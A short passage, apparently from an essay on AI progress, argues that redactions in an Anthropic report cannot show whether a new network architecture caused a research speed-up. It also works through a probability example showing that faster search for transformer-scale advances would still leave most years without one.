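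A new architecture could still have contributed to the speed-up. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which would certainly include an unpublished network design. It would also include a recipe for training data or a better way to run experiments, so the redactions give little reason to favour one explanation over another.

A lack of new architectures also wouldn't show that the search for them had failed to speed up. In the earlier illustration, the chance of an advance as big as the transformer in any year is about 10%. If the whole field searched 2.5 times as effectively, that chance would rise to about 24%, so about three years in four would still pass without such an advance.
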